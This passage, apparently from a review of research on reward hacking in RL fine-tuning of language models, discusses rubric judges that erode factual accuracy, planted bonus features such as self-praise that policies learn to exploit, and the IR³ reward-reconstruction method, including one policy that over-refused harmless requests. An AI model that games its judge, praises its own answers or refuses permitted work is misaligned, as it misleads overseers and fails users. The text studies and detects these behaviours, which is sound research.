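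Training with a stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The panel also compared responses from the medical policy trained this way with those from the starting model. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

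The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things a response should include and about 9% to checking facts or avoiding unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this imbalance caused the decline, but their evidence is correlational, and they trained only one policy in each setting. Whatever the cause, a breakdown by these criteria would show what training had added to the responses and largely miss what had become worse.

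In ordinary training, nobody knows all the unlisted qualities that a judge rewards, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known one in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They raised a judge's score by 0.5 whenever a response had a feature that no criterion in the rubric mentioned. The four features they tested were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a set format. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each bonus on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions.

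In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus, while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The policy that learned self-praise on the health questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, while a policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4. The rubric's terms could not have explained why the first policy praised its own answers.

In the other two runs, the policy never learned to earn the bonus. The researchers suspect that it so rarely produced a blessing when following instructions, or the set format when answering health questions, that training had almost nothing to reinforce. But under the ideal formula, with a β of 0.1, a bonus of 0.5 should multiply the odds of a response that has the feature, relative to an otherwise equal one without it, by about 148, however rare the feature was at the start. A term can therefore be part of the reward without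 visibly affecting the policy.

These experiments measured behaviour, and the policies' aims, if they have any, are harder to establish. A policy that praises its own answers may have learned to please the judge, or it may just have learned to end its answers with praise. To tell which, researchers would have to test the policy where the two would lead to different responses, for example by telling it in the prompt that the grader dislikes self-praise.

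### Is explaining the reward enough?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, they want to explain why a trained model gave an unsatisfactory response. They reason that if the model wrote the response, the reward model must have given it a high reward, so "it suffices to explain" that reward.

Their explanation traces the reward to preference pairs in the training data. For each training pair, Liu and colleagues take the numbers from which the reward model calculates its score as a weighted sum, and subtract those for the rejected response from those for the preferred one. They then look for nearby pairs whose differences, when averaged with suitable weights v_i, reproduce the numbers for the response they want to explain. If they succeed, the reward is

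R(x, y) = Σ v_i [R(preferred response in pair i) − R(rejected response in pair i)].

This is another additive breakdown, with training comparisons as its terms. It has the same weakness as other breakdowns, because many sets of comparisons may add up to the same reward. Liu and colleagues choose a set close to the response, but closeness doesn't show that those comparisons caused the reward.

To test the explanations, they partly reversed the reward model's training on the pairs they had identified. They then trained the policy further with the altered reward model on the prompts that had produced unsatisfactory responses. The new responses beat the old ones in 69% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the model, dataset, training algorithm and evaluator. The policy also improved on prompts it had not seen. In one setting, GPT-4 preferred its responses over the starting model's 78.5% of the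 time, up from 68.0%.

The method evidently helps improve a policy. The improvement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right, because the policy also received extra training on the prompts where it had failed. Reversing the training on an equal number of randomly chosen pairs would show how much of the improvement depended on choosing the right pairs.

Even a correct explanation of the reward would not always be enough. In the worked example, the trained model usually writes A although B has the higher reward, so one can't infer from a response that its reward was high. The ideal formula shows what the reward does explain:

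log[π*(y)/π_0(y)] = R(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

The left-hand side measures how much more likely the response became during training. Anyone with access to both the starting model and the trained model can calculate it. If the response is no more likely under the trained model, its reward is a poor explanation of why it appeared. If the response became a thousand times more likely, the reward may be most of the explanation, although imperfect training can also raise a response's probability for reasons unrelated to its reward.

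Liu and colleagues' view is most plausible when β is small. Vojnovic and Yun calculate that with a β of 0.04, the default in a widely used software library, a policy trained with GRPO may mostly reflect the reward. But their calculation assumes training has converged, and the two policies that never found their bonus show that real training can stop well before that point.

### Reconstructing a reward from the trained model

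Another approach is to infer the reward from how training changed the model. *IR³* does this using only responses from the starting model and the trained one, without access to the original reward model. It rearranges the ideal formula to give

R(x, y) = β log[π(y)/π_0(y)] + β log Z(x).

A response that became much more likely must then have had a high reward. Calculating Z(x) would require adding up every possible response, so *IR³* uses a method that avoids it:

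1. For each prompt, it collects one response from the trained model and four from the starting model. A new network learns to score the responses so that the trained model's response stands out.
2. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's score into features. Its training specifically penalises errors that would change the score.
3. The researchers supply 100 to 500 examples of responses known to exploit the reward. *IR³* flags the features that raise the scores of these examples and contribute unusually heavily to them, by more than two standard deviations.

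To check the first step, the researchers trained policies on five known reward models and compared the reconstructed scores with the true ones. The correlations averaged about 0.86, ranging from 0.81 for ArmoRM to the often-quoted 0.89. The researchers also trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new policies' responses to the originals' in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. Both tests concern only the total reward, so they do not show that the features match the terms of the original reward, such as ArmoRM's 19 outputs.

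The flagged features were fairly good at detecting responses that exploited the reward. Across three kinds of exploitation, they ranked a random exploiting response above a random ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time. The original reward did so 68% to 72% of the time, and simple rules, such as checking length, did so 58% to 79% of the time. For a policy that had learned to write too much, *IR³* flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups based on GPT-4o's descriptions: needless elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

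The researchers also trained policies to avoid the flagged features. In a policy that had become too cautious, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is better evidence than detection alone that the features influence behaviour. But the method needs examples of the exploitation it is meant to detect, so it is poorly suited to finding kinds that nobody has noticed.

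The researchers concede that a model's behaviour cannot identify a unique reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt would give the same policy. This does not affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but two other ambiguities do. If β is unknown, so is the scale of the reward. A shift of 0.5 towards B could come from a reward gap of 0.05 with a β of 0.1, or from a gap of 0.5 with a β of 1. Even if the total reward were known, many different sets of terms could add up to it.

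*IR³* therefore aims only for a reward that explains the change in behaviour, which need not be the reward that developers used. For the policy in Dymetman's example that nearly always wrote the third output, *IR³* would give that output a much higher reward than the second, although their true rewards were equal. The reconstructed reward would differ from the true one but would correctly describe how the policy had changed. It still wouldn't show that the policy calculates anything like this reward when it writes.
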